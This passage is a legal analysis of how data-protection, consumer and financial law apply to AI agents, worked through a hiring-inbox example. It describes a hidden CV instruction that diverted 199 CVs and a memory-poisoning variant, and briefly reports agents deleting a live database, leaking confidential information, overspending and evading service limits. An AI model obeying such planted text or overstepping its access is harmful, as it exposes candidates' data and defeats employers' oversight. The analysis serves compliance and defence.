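*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that knowing who the controller is settles who is liable for the processing, but not whether anyone had authorised the action or whether it was proportionate.

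### Where each candidate's data go

The employer is a controller throughout the task, because the assistant is doing the employer's hiring. The one exception is probably the diversion of the 199 CVs by the hidden line. The employer never chose the purpose of that diversion, although it still had a duty to keep the CVs secure. The table shows the likely position of everyone else.

| Step | Who else receives data | Likely role | Did the assistant need the data? |
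|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans the task | Vendor, and the AI developer if it hosts the model | Processors | It has no candidate data yet |
| 2. Reads emails and CVs | The same two | Processors | The applications, but not the rest of the mailbox |
| 3. Searches the web | Search engine | Depends on its terms | Perhaps work history, but not politics |
| 4. Gets scores | Scoring service | Processor, or controller for its own uses | At most the facts the score depends on |
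| 5. Saves notes | Vendor, if it hosts the memory | Processor | Little, once the job is filled |
| 6. Sends replies | Mail provider | Processor | Name, address and outcome |

A candidate's details may therefore reach four outside organisations (the vendor, the AI developer, the search engine and the scoring service) before anyone at the employer opens the CV.

The AEPD sorts tool calls by what passes between the agent and the service. A service that only supplies non-personal data, such as opening hours, and can't link the request to anyone has no data-protection role. A service that receives personal data to do part of the controller's work is a processor. One that supplies or receives data for its own purposes, such as an insurer that receives a hospital's bills, is a controller in its own right.

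A search provider that uses a candidate's name only to return results for the employer looks like a processor, while one that also keeps the query to build advertising profiles is a controller for that use, even though the assistant sends the same request to both. The AEPD therefore wants controllers to check each service's terms, and to keep checking because online providers often change them without notice. The vendor's and the AI developer's terms need the same checks, since either company would become a controller if it trained a model on the CVs for its own benefit.

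Under the GDPR, a processor also needs the controller's written authorisation to bring in another processor. If the vendor supplies the scoring service as part of its product, the employer must have agreed to this beforehand. The assistant can't give that agreement on the employer's behalf halfway through the task.

### The Like button and the scoring service

Responsibility is harder to divide when a service does something for the employer and also has its own use for the data. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in a case about Fashion ID, an online clothing retailer that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. When someone opened the page, their browser sent personal data to Facebook, whether or not they clicked the button or had a Facebook account. The retailer had no influence over what Facebook then did with the data.

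In *Fashion ID* (2019), the CJEU assessed who controlled each stage of the processing separately. Fashion ID, an online clothing retailer, had embedded Facebook's Like button on its website, knowing that the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The two companies jointly controlled the collection and transmission of that data, which would not have happened without the button. Both also gained commercially, the retailer through publicity for its products on Facebook. But Fashion ID was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The Court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible, and that a company can be a joint controller without having access to the data. The judgment interpreted the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR defines a controller in essentially the same way.

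Suppose the scoring service returns a number and also keeps the CVs to improve its own product. By the Court's reasoning, the employer and the service would both answer for sending the CVs, but only the service would answer for the later product development. The law firm Wiggin notes that if joint controllers rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires weighing an organisation's aims against people's rights, each needs its own interest in the transfer. The employer can cite its need to fill the job, but the service would have to justify collecting CVs from people who have never heard of it.

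The retailer in *Fashion ID* embedded the button deliberately, whereas the recruiter may not have known that the scoring service existed. The employer should probably still count as a controller, even if it argues that it never decided to send anything to the service. The Court reads "controller" broadly to give people effective protection, and the employer deployed an assistant that had a link to the service and used it for the employer's own purpose. If the employer were not responsible, there might be nobody to hold responsible for sending the data.

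The vendor may share that responsibility, because it built the link and knows what the link transmits. If it also earns a commission on each score, its position is very close to Fashion ID's. A vendor that only gives employers the option to switch the link on looks more like a processor.

The German court that referred the case to the CJEU objected that a duty to inform visitors might amount to a ban on embedding third-party content, because a website operator doesn't know what an outside company will do with the data. Agent vendors could make the same objection. The CJEU avoided this problem by limiting the operator's duty to the stages it controls. Similarly, an employer would have to tell candidates that it sends their details to a scoring service, but not how the service develops its product. The employer can manage this provided it knows which services its assistant uses.

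### "Clear the hiring inbox" as a purpose

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break EU law, reproduces Article 5 of the GDPR. An agent can easily breach two of the article's principles. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes.

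What is necessary depends on the purpose. If the employer wants to check which applicants meet five requirements in a job advertisement, the CVs are probably enough and the web searches are excessive. If the employer wants to find the best people, almost any fact about a candidate might help. The recruiter's instruction fits either purpose, so the assistant in effect chooses one when it chooses its steps.

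The ICO warns against overly broad purposes and says that organisations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". The people it consulted disagreed about how to apply data minimisation. Some wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may access for each purpose, perhaps widening its access once it has proved reliable. Others preferred to start with more access, because agents perform better and personalise more when they have more context. Better performance is a benefit, but it doesn't make the extra data necessary for a narrower purpose.

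The AEPD gives examples of how minimisation could work in practice. An agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. The AEPD also applies the principle to each operation within a task. A program that proofreads an email doesn't need the recipient's name, and the program that sends it doesn't need to analyse the text. In the hiring inbox, the scoring service could receive skills and experience without names, addresses or photographs.

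Agents can also use old data for new purposes. Suppose the assistant finds an applicant in the company's customer database and reads their past complaints. The GDPR allows this only if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, and judging a job applicant hardly seems compatible with handling a customer's complaint. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats as an open question when an agent's retrieval of stored data falls within the original purpose. India's data-protection law is stricter. It has no compatibility test, so a new purpose needs consent or must be among the uses the law lists.

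An assessment before deployment can't fully resolve these questions. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* explains that the same agent can comply with the GDPR in one conversation and breach it in the next, with no change to its code, prompt or model. The paper proposes a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor turns the agent's actions into a list of events, labels each with the type of data and the purpose, checks the list against rules on consent, purpose limitation, minimisation and erasure, and blocks any event that breaks a rule. *From Rights to Runtime Privacy Engineering for Agentic AI* also recommends checking outgoing data against the purpose.

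Such a monitor could stop the assistant from sending a photograph to the scoring service if someone had written a rule against it. A rule that recognises whether a ten-year-old news story is relevant to a job would be much harder to write. The method also relies on correct labels, and the researchers tested it on only four case studies.

### Sensitive data that nobody asked for

The GDPR generally prohibits using "special categories" of data, such as health, religion and political opinions, unless an exception in Article 9 applies. If the assistant records or uses the political opinions it inferred from the rally photograph, the employer needs an exception, even though nobody at the company wanted that information.

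The ICO expects organisations to consider before deployment whether their agent could infer such data. If it could, they must either have a legal basis and an applicable exception and tell people about the possibility, or restrict the agent technically. The ICO doubts that explicit consent will work unless people have a genuine choice. Job applicants rarely do, since they might not get the job if they refuse. The realistic option for an employer is therefore to restrict the search, for example to professional profiles that candidates have linked in their CVs.

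The AEPD warns more strongly about "deep research" agents, which can go through hundreds of online sources by themselves. Without controls, they may scrape personal data on a large scale and compile exhaustive reports on individuals without a legal basis. The hiring assistant does this 200 times on a smaller scale.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, appears not to have published guidelines specifically on AI agents. Its closest text is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July. The draft covers private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI, so it doesn't apply directly to an assistant that looks people up to judge them. Some of its suggested measures would still help, including precise criteria for what to collect and a list of sites to avoid because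 they typically contain certain kinds of data.

According to Europrivacy, the EDPB holds that Article 9 has no general exemption for sensitive data collected by scraping and that each case must be assessed separately. An employer would presumably find it harder to justify processing such data than a model developer would, because the employer searched for the candidate by name, while the developer can say it has no interest in any particular person.

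### What the assistant remembers

It is unclear how long the employer may keep the notes from step 5. The GDPR's storage limitation principle allows an organisation to keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require, but agents have memory so that information remains available after a task ends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists how this principle applies to agent memory as another open question.

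In the AEPD's account of how agents work, memory is separate from the model, and a different company may run the memory. Short-term memory lasts for one run of a task. Long-term memory can hold facts, records of past actions and rules for doing a job, which need different treatment. A rule that invitations must include the office address can stay indefinitely because it contains no personal data, but a note that a candidate seemed nervous can't.

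The AEPD describes two extremes for organising an agent's memory, which are putting everything in one store and letting the agent pick what to use, or keeping separate memory for each activity, case and user. It recommends that controllers consider separation, with fixed deletion dates, and lets them decide how much to separate. A password that someone provides for one purpose should not be available when the agent is working on another. If the hiring assistant had a separate store for each vacancy, notes on a rejected applicant would not resurface when the company later dealt with the same person as a customer.

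Separation also limits the spread of mistakes. The people the ICO consulted pointed out that one inaccurate item in an agent's memory, whether the agent found it or made it up, can affect many later decisions. If the assistant wrongly notes that a candidate lied about a degree, a shared memory could carry the error into every future application.

Nannini and colleagues connect data protection to the problem of agents that drift as their memory grows. They argue that data protection and the AI Act's conformity assessment lead to the same design, a limited memory that people can inspect and erase. An employer that deletes the agent's notes after each hiring round would remove both personal data and one cause of drift.

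Activity logs are a second kind of memory. They let the employer trace what happened to a CV, but they can also contain copies of the CV and a detailed record of how the recruiter works. If several departments use the same outside model, its logs may collect personal data from all of them. The AEPD recommends keeping as little content as possible in the shared component and holding the detailed log separately for each activity, under the controller's own rules. This should be compatible with the AI Act's logging requirement, which is that events be traceable, not that every component keep its own copy.

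### Services that nobody chose in advance

The GDPR requires several duties to be met before data move. Any processor must be under contract. Candidates are entitled to know who will receive their data, or at least what kinds of recipient. If the recipient is outside the EU, the employer generally needs either an official finding that the country protects data adequately or specific safeguards, often standard clauses that the recipient has signed. When an assistant discovers a useful service in the middle of a task, none of this is in place for that service. The AEPD adds that an agent might accept a service's terms or consent to its data use just to get access. If the safeguards required for an international transfer are missing, the AEPD advises redesigning the agent or considering a different one.

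The AEPD's main practical solution is a catalogue of permitted services that lists each one's version, reliability and suitable uses. The controller can then allow only some of these services for each activity. For example, an agent that answers questions about regulations doesn't need web access if it has an up-to-date collection of them. Controllers can also require a rigid format for what the agent sends to each tool.

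A permitted list would solve much of the problem in the hiring inbox, because the employer could check the contract, location and terms of every service beforehand. The list has to be specific, though, because approving "web browser" as a single tool would give the agent access to most of the internet.

The AEPD also recommends circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when it gets stuck in a loop, strays from its goal or starts accessing data in bulk. The guidance mentions "hard step limits" in the heading but doesn't explain how to set one. A step limit alone would be a crude privacy measure, since the assistant could send all 200 CVs to the scoring service in one call.

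A further measure, the "rule of 2", comes from browser security. The AEPD uses it as a minimum standard. An agent may have at most two of these abilities without human supervision:

- processing material that the organisation doesn't control, such as incoming email
- accessing sensitive information
- taking actions automatically

The hiring assistant has all three. It can't avoid emails from strangers or the personal data in CVs, so a person would have to approve its actions, which clearly include the 200 replies. On a strict reading, a person would also have to approve every web search and scoring request, because the AEPD regards calls to outside services as outputs. That would add hundreds of approvals, so the recruiter might do better to drop the searches and scores.

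The AEPD acknowledges that the rule is mainly about cybersecurity. An agent could follow it and still collect too much data or rely on outdated information, so the rule can't replace an assessment of purpose and necessity.

The ICO is less specific. It states that its report is not "guidance", as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes, and calls the contents "early thoughts". It compares controlled access to least privilege, but considers it unclear which technical measures will let agents both perform well and process data appropriately. The two regulators differ more in how much detail they offer than in what they think the law requires.

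### Information in the wrong context

Gardhouse and colleagues approach privacy through the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's concept of "contextual integrity", which holds that information should move in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it. An assistant that books a medical appointment may need to send the clinic a patient's medical history, but not their bank balance. Sending information can be wrong even when it is accurate, secure and accessible to the assistant.

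Agents make it more likely that information will reach the wrong people, because they work across settings that people usually keep apart. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which a startup's agent disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition to an outside party, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. They also worry about one company running several agents, such as a calendar agent, a financial agent and a browsing agent. Each may hold only appropriate information, but the company could combine that information or lose all of it in a single breach.

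They conclude that the AI Act does not adequately address this problem. Its data-governance article covers the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, and works best for fixed datasets with a known purpose. But much of what shapes an agent's behaviour arrives later, like the CVs in the inbox. Under the Act, deployers are also expected to use the provider's information when carrying out a data-protection impact assessment, but such an assessment depends on someone being able to describe the processing beforehand. Developers of the most capable models have continuing duties but rarely see how customers use their models. Vendors and employers are closer to where harm occurs, but their data duties mostly apply before the agent is used, so it is unclear who must deal with privacy risks that emerge while it is working.

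This is a convincing account of the AI Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act leaves the main regulation of personal data to the GDPR. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule already provides much of the protection that contextual integrity calls for. A clinic that received a patient's history for an appointment can't simply pass it to a lender. The protection is weaker when one broad purpose, such as "personal assistance", covers both health and money. The GDPR also exempts individuals' purely personal activities, and the AEPD leaves domestic use out of its guidance. Someone whose assistant sends a friend's medical news to the wrong person may have no duties under the GDPR, although the company that supplies the assistant may have some.

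Ana Beduschi, a professor at the University of Exeter, defends the GDPR as an appropriate baseline. In the university's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, Beduschi describes agents as tools, not controllers, but accepts that they may shape the processing by choosing methods and the order of tasks. Beduschi therefore wants to support the GDPR with documentation, audits, impact assessments and continuous monitoring. As agents become more autonomous, Beduschi thinks people should shift from taking part in individual decisions towards supervising the whole system, with the power to adjust or stop it.

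The National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) argues for more radical change. It argues that lawmakers need to rethink privacy law because agents challenge its assumptions, including those about consent, purpose limitation and the line between personal and non-personal data.

The hiring inbox example supports Beduschi's position. Existing rules cover most of what went wrong, and an employer could comply by stating a narrow purpose, limiting the assistant to approved services and deleting its notes. The case for rethinking the law is stronger for personal assistants that people buy to handle whatever comes up, because their makers can't easily specify a purpose in advance without making the product less attractive.

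Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for a number of global technology companies. In September, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the DPC expected more cases involving AI agents. On 4 December, the DPC (2026) said it had been in contact with several of those companies in recent weeks about AI agents, other personalised tools and the training of related models.

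## Automated decisions, individual rights and security when an agent handles personal data

A company can break data-protection law by letting its agent reject people without human involvement, even if it states a narrow purpose for the agent, approves every service the agent uses and deletes the agent's notes on time. The law also gives those people rights over their data and requires the company to keep the data secure. All these duties apply to the hiring inbox, but they are hard to carry out if nobody can tell which step was the decision or where the data went.

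### Finding the decision in a chain of steps

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

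Most of an agent's steps are not decisions in themselves. *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance on the UK version of the rule, covers whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether that decision is significant, and whether it lacks meaningful human involvement. The ICO wants organisations to consider these questions together, because an organisation that mistakes another step for the decision will look for human involvement in the wrong place.

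Suppose the assistant ranks the 200 applicants and shows the recruiter the top 20, and the recruiter reads those CVs carefully before inviting anyone. The other 180 are still rejected on the ranking alone, because nobody looks at them. The recruiter is even less involved in the original example, having typed "clear the hiring inbox" before reading any application.

Many employers told the ICO that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator found that there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

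### When a score is the decision

An automated decision can also come before the rejection. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay loans. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank would have to explain one it did not understand.

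If the hiring assistant rejects everyone who scores below 60, the outside scoring service is therefore probably making the decisions in step 4 and has duties under Article 22. Having the recruiter sign off the rejections would not change that if the recruiter nearly always followed the score. The service may not know it has these duties, since it can't see what the assistant does with its scores.

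The answer is less clear if the assistant combines the score with the CV and the web searches. The assistant's own ranking is then more likely to count as the decision, which would make the employer responsible. The employer could test how much the score matters by comparing scores with outcomes, or by changing a score and checking whether the ranking changes.

Either way, the 180 rejections are hard to justify under the GDPR. Consent is unreliable when people need a job. European data-protection authorities accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications. But a recruiter could read 200 applications in about ten hours.

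In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing this condition so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. An employer could then meet the condition even if its staff had time to read the CVs. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026, and the current Article 22 applies until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a new text.

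### The same rejections in Britain and California

The UK has already relaxed its rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. California's privacy regulator has taken a third approach, with rules that apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions.

| Law | May the assistant reject people by itself? | What candidates can expect |
|---|---|---|
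| GDPR | Only with contractual necessity, legal authorisation or explicit consent | Generally human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision |
| UK law | Generally yes, but with restrictions if the decision uses special-category data | Information about the decision, plus the same three safeguards |
| California's rules | Yes | Notice beforehand, an explanation on request, and a right to opt out, with exceptions |

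In the UK, if the assistant infers a candidate's politics from the rally photograph in step 3 and gives that inference even slight weight, the decision is partly based on special-category data. The employer then generally needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest, but it may not know that the assistant made the inference.

The UK may also treat the scoring service more leniently than *SCHUFA* does. In one of the ICO's examples, an insurer scores drivers from their social media posts and uses the scores to set premiums. The ICO classes the scoring as profiling and the setting of the premium as the automated decision. The insurer does both, so the example doesn't settle how the rules apply when another company supplies the score. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* reports that the ICO expects to publish final guidance later in 2026, before a statutory code of practice on AI and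 automated decisions. Meanwhile, the ICO expects recruiters to check for bias every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

California has the most concrete test of human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who spends ten seconds on each approval would probably fail the analysis requirement.

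Employers in California don't have to offer an opt-out from a hiring system that they use only to assess people's ability to do the job, provided it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An assistant that reads old news stories about candidates might not qualify for this exception, but the employer could let candidates appeal the decision to a person instead of offering an opt-out. These rules would apply to the EU employer in the example only if it also did business in California and was large enough, or handled enough personal data, to fall under the state's privacy law.

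### A candidate asks to see the file

Suppose the scoring service confuses a candidate's CV with someone else's, and the candidate suspects a mistake. The GDPR gives them several ways to find out what happened and respond.

The employer should already have told candidates how it would use their CVs. For information from other sources, such as the web searches, it generally has up to a month to tell them. An exemption applies where telling them would take disproportionate effort, but the employer can hardly rely on it when it has everyone's email address.

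The candidate can then ask for a copy of the data, which the employer must normally supply within a month. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that people who ask are entitled to know the actual recipients of their data, unless the organisation can't identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The employer would therefore have to name the scoring service. If the rejection was an automated decision, the candidate can also ask how it was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, so a copy of the algorithm would not be enough.

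The employer can answer these questions only if it can find the data, which are now in several places.

| Where the data are | Finding them | Correcting or deleting them |
|---|---|---|
| The text the model worked from | The AI developer may keep a copy for a limited time | Usually a matter of waiting for the copy to expire |
| The assistant's memory | Easy if each note names the candidate | A note is easy to delete, but conclusions drawn from it may remain elsewhere |
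| Logs | The vendor may have to search them | A correction may need a new entry, so that the original record survives |
| The scoring service | The employer or the candidate must ask the service | The employer must normally pass on any correction or deletion |

In a similar example from the ICO, a lettings company's agent judges a potential tenant on incorrect information. If the agent has drawn on many sources and made its own inferences, the company may struggle to find both the original error and everything that followed from it. The hiring assistant might have turned the wrong score into a note that the candidate was "not suitable for technical roles", and correcting the score would not remove that note.

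Correcting the data also doesn't reopen the rejection. To reopen it, the candidate needs the right to contest an automated decision, which is one reason it matters whether the ranking counts as one. Deleting the data can make a challenge harder because it also deletes the evidence. The GDPR lets an employer refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims, so the employer could keep the log of a disputed rejection for some time.

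### Security rules for what the agent can reach

Of the GDPR's rules, the security duty in Article 32 comes closest to governing the environment in which an agent runs. It requires controllers and processors to take technical and organisational measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. Its examples include encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. Access limits, network restrictions and backups for an agent fit easily within this duty.

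Unlike the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, Article 32 already applies, whether or not the assistant is high-risk. It binds the employer and, as a processor, the vendor. A company that only supplies model software for others to run would have no duty under Article 32, because it processes none of the candidates' data.

The duty doesn't require perfect security. In a 2023 case about an attack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a leak doesn't by itself prove that the controller's measures were inadequate. The controller still has to prove that they were appropriate. The employer could reasonably say that nobody knows how to make a model ignore every hidden instruction, but it would find it harder to justify letting the assistant send attachments to any address.

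Agents also need protection against attacks that cause harm later. The ICO mentions attackers who distort an agent's goals or poison its memory. For example, a CV could contain a hidden instruction for the assistant to save a note praising the applicant, and the note would influence later hiring rounds even after the employer had deleted the email with the CV.

If processing is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must carry out a data-protection impact assessment before starting. The assessment describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and sets out measures to reduce the risks. The hiring inbox almost certainly needs one, because the assistant systematically evaluates people and decides who gets an interview. If the risk would still be high despite these measures, the employer must consult the data-protection authority before the processing starts.

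But the recruiter started the task with one sentence, so there was no obvious moment for an assessment. The ICO is concerned about staff who try out new uses for agents, and about temporary agents that exist for a single job. An employer can address this by assessing the assistant's accounts and tools before anyone gives it a task, and reviewing the assessment whenever the assistant gets new access. An assessment limited to the tasks staff said they planned would probably have missed the scoring service.

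### Whether a prompt injection is a reportable breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to them. That definition probably covers the assistant's forwarding of 199 CVs, although the employer might object that nobody stole a password and the assistant had permission to send email. European authorities already treat it as a breach when an employee emails personal data to the wrong person by mistake, and here a stranger caused the disclosure on purpose.

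The employer must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In one of the European Data Protection Board's 2021 examples, malicious code on an employment agency's website exposed 213 job application forms. The Board concluded that the agency had to inform both the authority and the applicants, even though the forms contained no special-category data. Forwarding the CVs is at least as serious a breach, so the employer should have to inform both too.

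The 72 hours start only when the employer is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. If the vendor notices first, it must tell the employer without undue delay. If neither reads the logs, the 72 hours may not start for months, although such a late discovery would itself be a sign of poor security.

A disclosure that no attacker caused is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant finds a new scoring service and sends it the same CVs. If the employer had limited the assistant to approved services and the assistant got around that limit, this looks like a breach. If the employer had set no limits, it is less clear that anyone breached security, though the transfer was probably unlawful for other reasons. An employer with careless settings could therefore have fewer breaches to report than a careful one. Authorities could avoid this result by treating the lack of limits as the security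 failure.

The Commission's proposed GDPR amendments would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification to the authority only when the risk to people is high. The leak of the 199 CVs would probably still require notification, but smaller leaks might not, and authorities would then learn less about how often agents cause them.

### What the ICO is asking

In October 2026, the ICO said it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the regulator was concerned about cases like the Hugging Face break-in. Data-protection law covers such incidents only as far as they involve personal data.

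The ICO also announced that ten large developers had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data, including clearer information and better ways for people to exercise their rights. Stan (2026) writes in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the commitments followed two years of scrutiny and that the ICO is checking whether the companies deliver. The changes should help people whose data developers use for training, but developers don't control an employer's agent settings.

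The ICO's call for evidence, which ran from 8 October to 20 November, deals with agents more directly. It is a 37-page document, and Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, explains that each of its six themes sets out a challenge, the ICO's expectations and the evidence it wants. In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026), Rijo counts 30 requests for evidence across the themes:

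- transparency (8), including summaries after each task that show what an agent did and with whose data
- data security (5), including tamper-evident logs that record which agent took each action
- accountability (5), including what developers should tell deployers about who is controller and who is processor
- automated decisions (5), including how logs can support lawful decisions made in several stages
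- lawful processing (4), including the legal basis for training models that coordinate other agents
- fairness and purpose limitation (3), including real examples of how companies judge whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one

The ICO also wants to know about session isolation, which means keeping one user's data away from another's. In the hiring case, this would stop the assistant from using a candidate's CV when it answers a question from someone in sales.

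These requests show that the ICO understands the problems fairly precisely but is still collecting solutions. It concedes that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges". The answers will inform its guidance and the statutory code, which it must consider when it enforces the law.

The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, finds that agents create no new set of data-protection requirements for the industry. But it says organisations need evidence of how their suppliers' systems work and shouldn't rely on contractual assurances alone. If the ICO applied this to recruitment, an employer would need more than the vendor's assurance that the scoring service was fair.

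### Harm without personal data

All these duties apply only when personal data is involved, and source code, stock levels and prices usually contain none. When Anthropic's vending-machine agent sold metal cubes below cost, the loss was not a data-protection matter. The pricing algorithms at German petrol stations made drivers pay more, but such software can work from competitors' prices without identifying drivers.

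The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database may have caused a personal data breach, even though nobody outside the company saw the data. The database probably held the names and bookings of car rental customers. If the agent had used the same access token to delete only source code, the security and notification duties would not have applied, however long the rental businesses had to stop work.

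A company that restricts its agent's access to protect customer records will often protect its code as well, because the same token may give access to both. But a data-protection authority can't order a company to restrict an agent that handles no personal data.

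## Consumer, financial, cybersecurity and liability law applied to an agent's actions

Many laws restrict what is done without specifying how. A shop that misleads a customer about refunds breaks consumer law whether the wrong information came from an employee, a leaflet or an AI agent. On this view, the gaps in the AI Act and the GDPR matter less than they seem to, because other laws already govern what the agent does.

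| What the agent does | Law that governs the act | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a customer that faulty goods can't go back | Consumer law | The statement was misleading and could affect the customer's choices |
| Moves money out of a customer's account | Financial and payment law | The firm lacked a licence, or the customer didn't consent |
| Rejects more applicants from one ethnic group | Equality law | The group was at a disadvantage that the employer can't justify |
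| Enters another company's server | Computer-misuse law | A person intended the access and had no permission |
| Deletes a client's database | Contract and negligence law | A broken promise or carelessness caused the loss |

The argument is strongest where the law depends on results, as equality law does here, and weaker where it depends on what somebody intended or agreed to. EU competition law, for example, prohibits agreements and concerted practices between competitors. If the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations each learned separately that high prices were profitable, there may have been no agreement or concerted practice, even though drivers paid more.

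### The firm answers for its agent

The UK's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, plus compensation for customers. One of the guidance's examples is a refund agent that sometimes ignores the shop's extended returns policy. The CMA wants the business to test such an agent before using it, have someone with suitable experience review its interactions regularly, and fix problems quickly.

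In the US, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has likewise refused to treat agents as independent actors, as Brinsa reports.

The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October 2026 extends the principle to personal AI agents, which act for consumers. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* reports its main points, which are that existing law, including competition, consumer, online safety, payments and cybersecurity law, applies to these products, and that organisations remain just as responsible for an agent they deploy, however autonomous it is. This is easiest to apply when a shop runs its own refund agent. With a personal agent, the consumer sets the task and a technology company runs the software, so people could disagree about who deploys it.

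On 16 November, the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the Minister for AI. The letter (DRCF, 2026) updates ministers on the regulators' joint work and sets out what they expect of firms. According to KBY Technologies, firms must check before launch whether they need a licence, and put safeguards in place against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. Banks and telecoms companies keep their duties to customers who act through an agent. The regulators also complained that developers' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore wants the government to be equally clear about agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. It has published no position on them.

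Neither document creates a new duty, and the regulators acknowledge that the existing ones are hard to apply. In April, their forum said that agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability and consent, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). An earlier paper, the DRCF's *The future of agentic AI*, notes that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes the process hard for the user to follow. Customers may also struggle to contest an agent's refusal of a refund. The law firm Ashurst points out that an agent that collects information from several websites for its user might count as a search engine under the UK's Online Safety Act.

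### When an agent needs a financial licence

Financial law can stop a product before it harms anyone, because a firm needs permission to carry out certain activities. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which grants that permission in the UK, set out its position on 24 November. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

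Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, says the need for a licence begins when an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging a loan. That is a useful rule of thumb, but some information needs a licence too. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists financial advice, financial promotions and certain information services among the activities that can require a licence, along with payments and credit broking. An assistant that lists savings rates probably doesn't need a licence, but one that remembers the user's salary and mortgage and recommends a particular investment may be giving regulated advice. The FCA accepts that such personal context makes the legal questions harder.

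A company can't avoid the licensing requirement by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides what needs a licence. The FCA tells companies to look at what their agents actually do, which suits agents better than the AI Act's reliance on the provider's stated purpose. The FCA expects some products that need no licence at launch to need one later, and it plans to keep assessing them as they change. It says it will use its powers against unlicensed services if necessary.

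Banks and other licensed firms, along with their senior managers, remain responsible for AI the firms buy from someone else. They must understand how much autonomy a system has and which controls it needs, in normal operation and under stress. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that on 30 November the FCA followed up with examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

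The rules for payments are less settled. The FCA asks firms to consider whether they should accept a payment that an agent has instructed, or one from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities this could create, but it doesn't answer these questions.

Suppose someone tells a shopping agent to buy printer ink for under £30, and it spends £300. UK payment rules generally make a bank refund payments the customer did not authorise. This customer authorised the agent to pay, and may have given it the means to do so, but never agreed to this payment. The bank could reasonably say it followed a valid instruction. The customer might have a better claim against the agent's supplier, depending on the contract and on whether the agent or the shop's web page caused the mistake.

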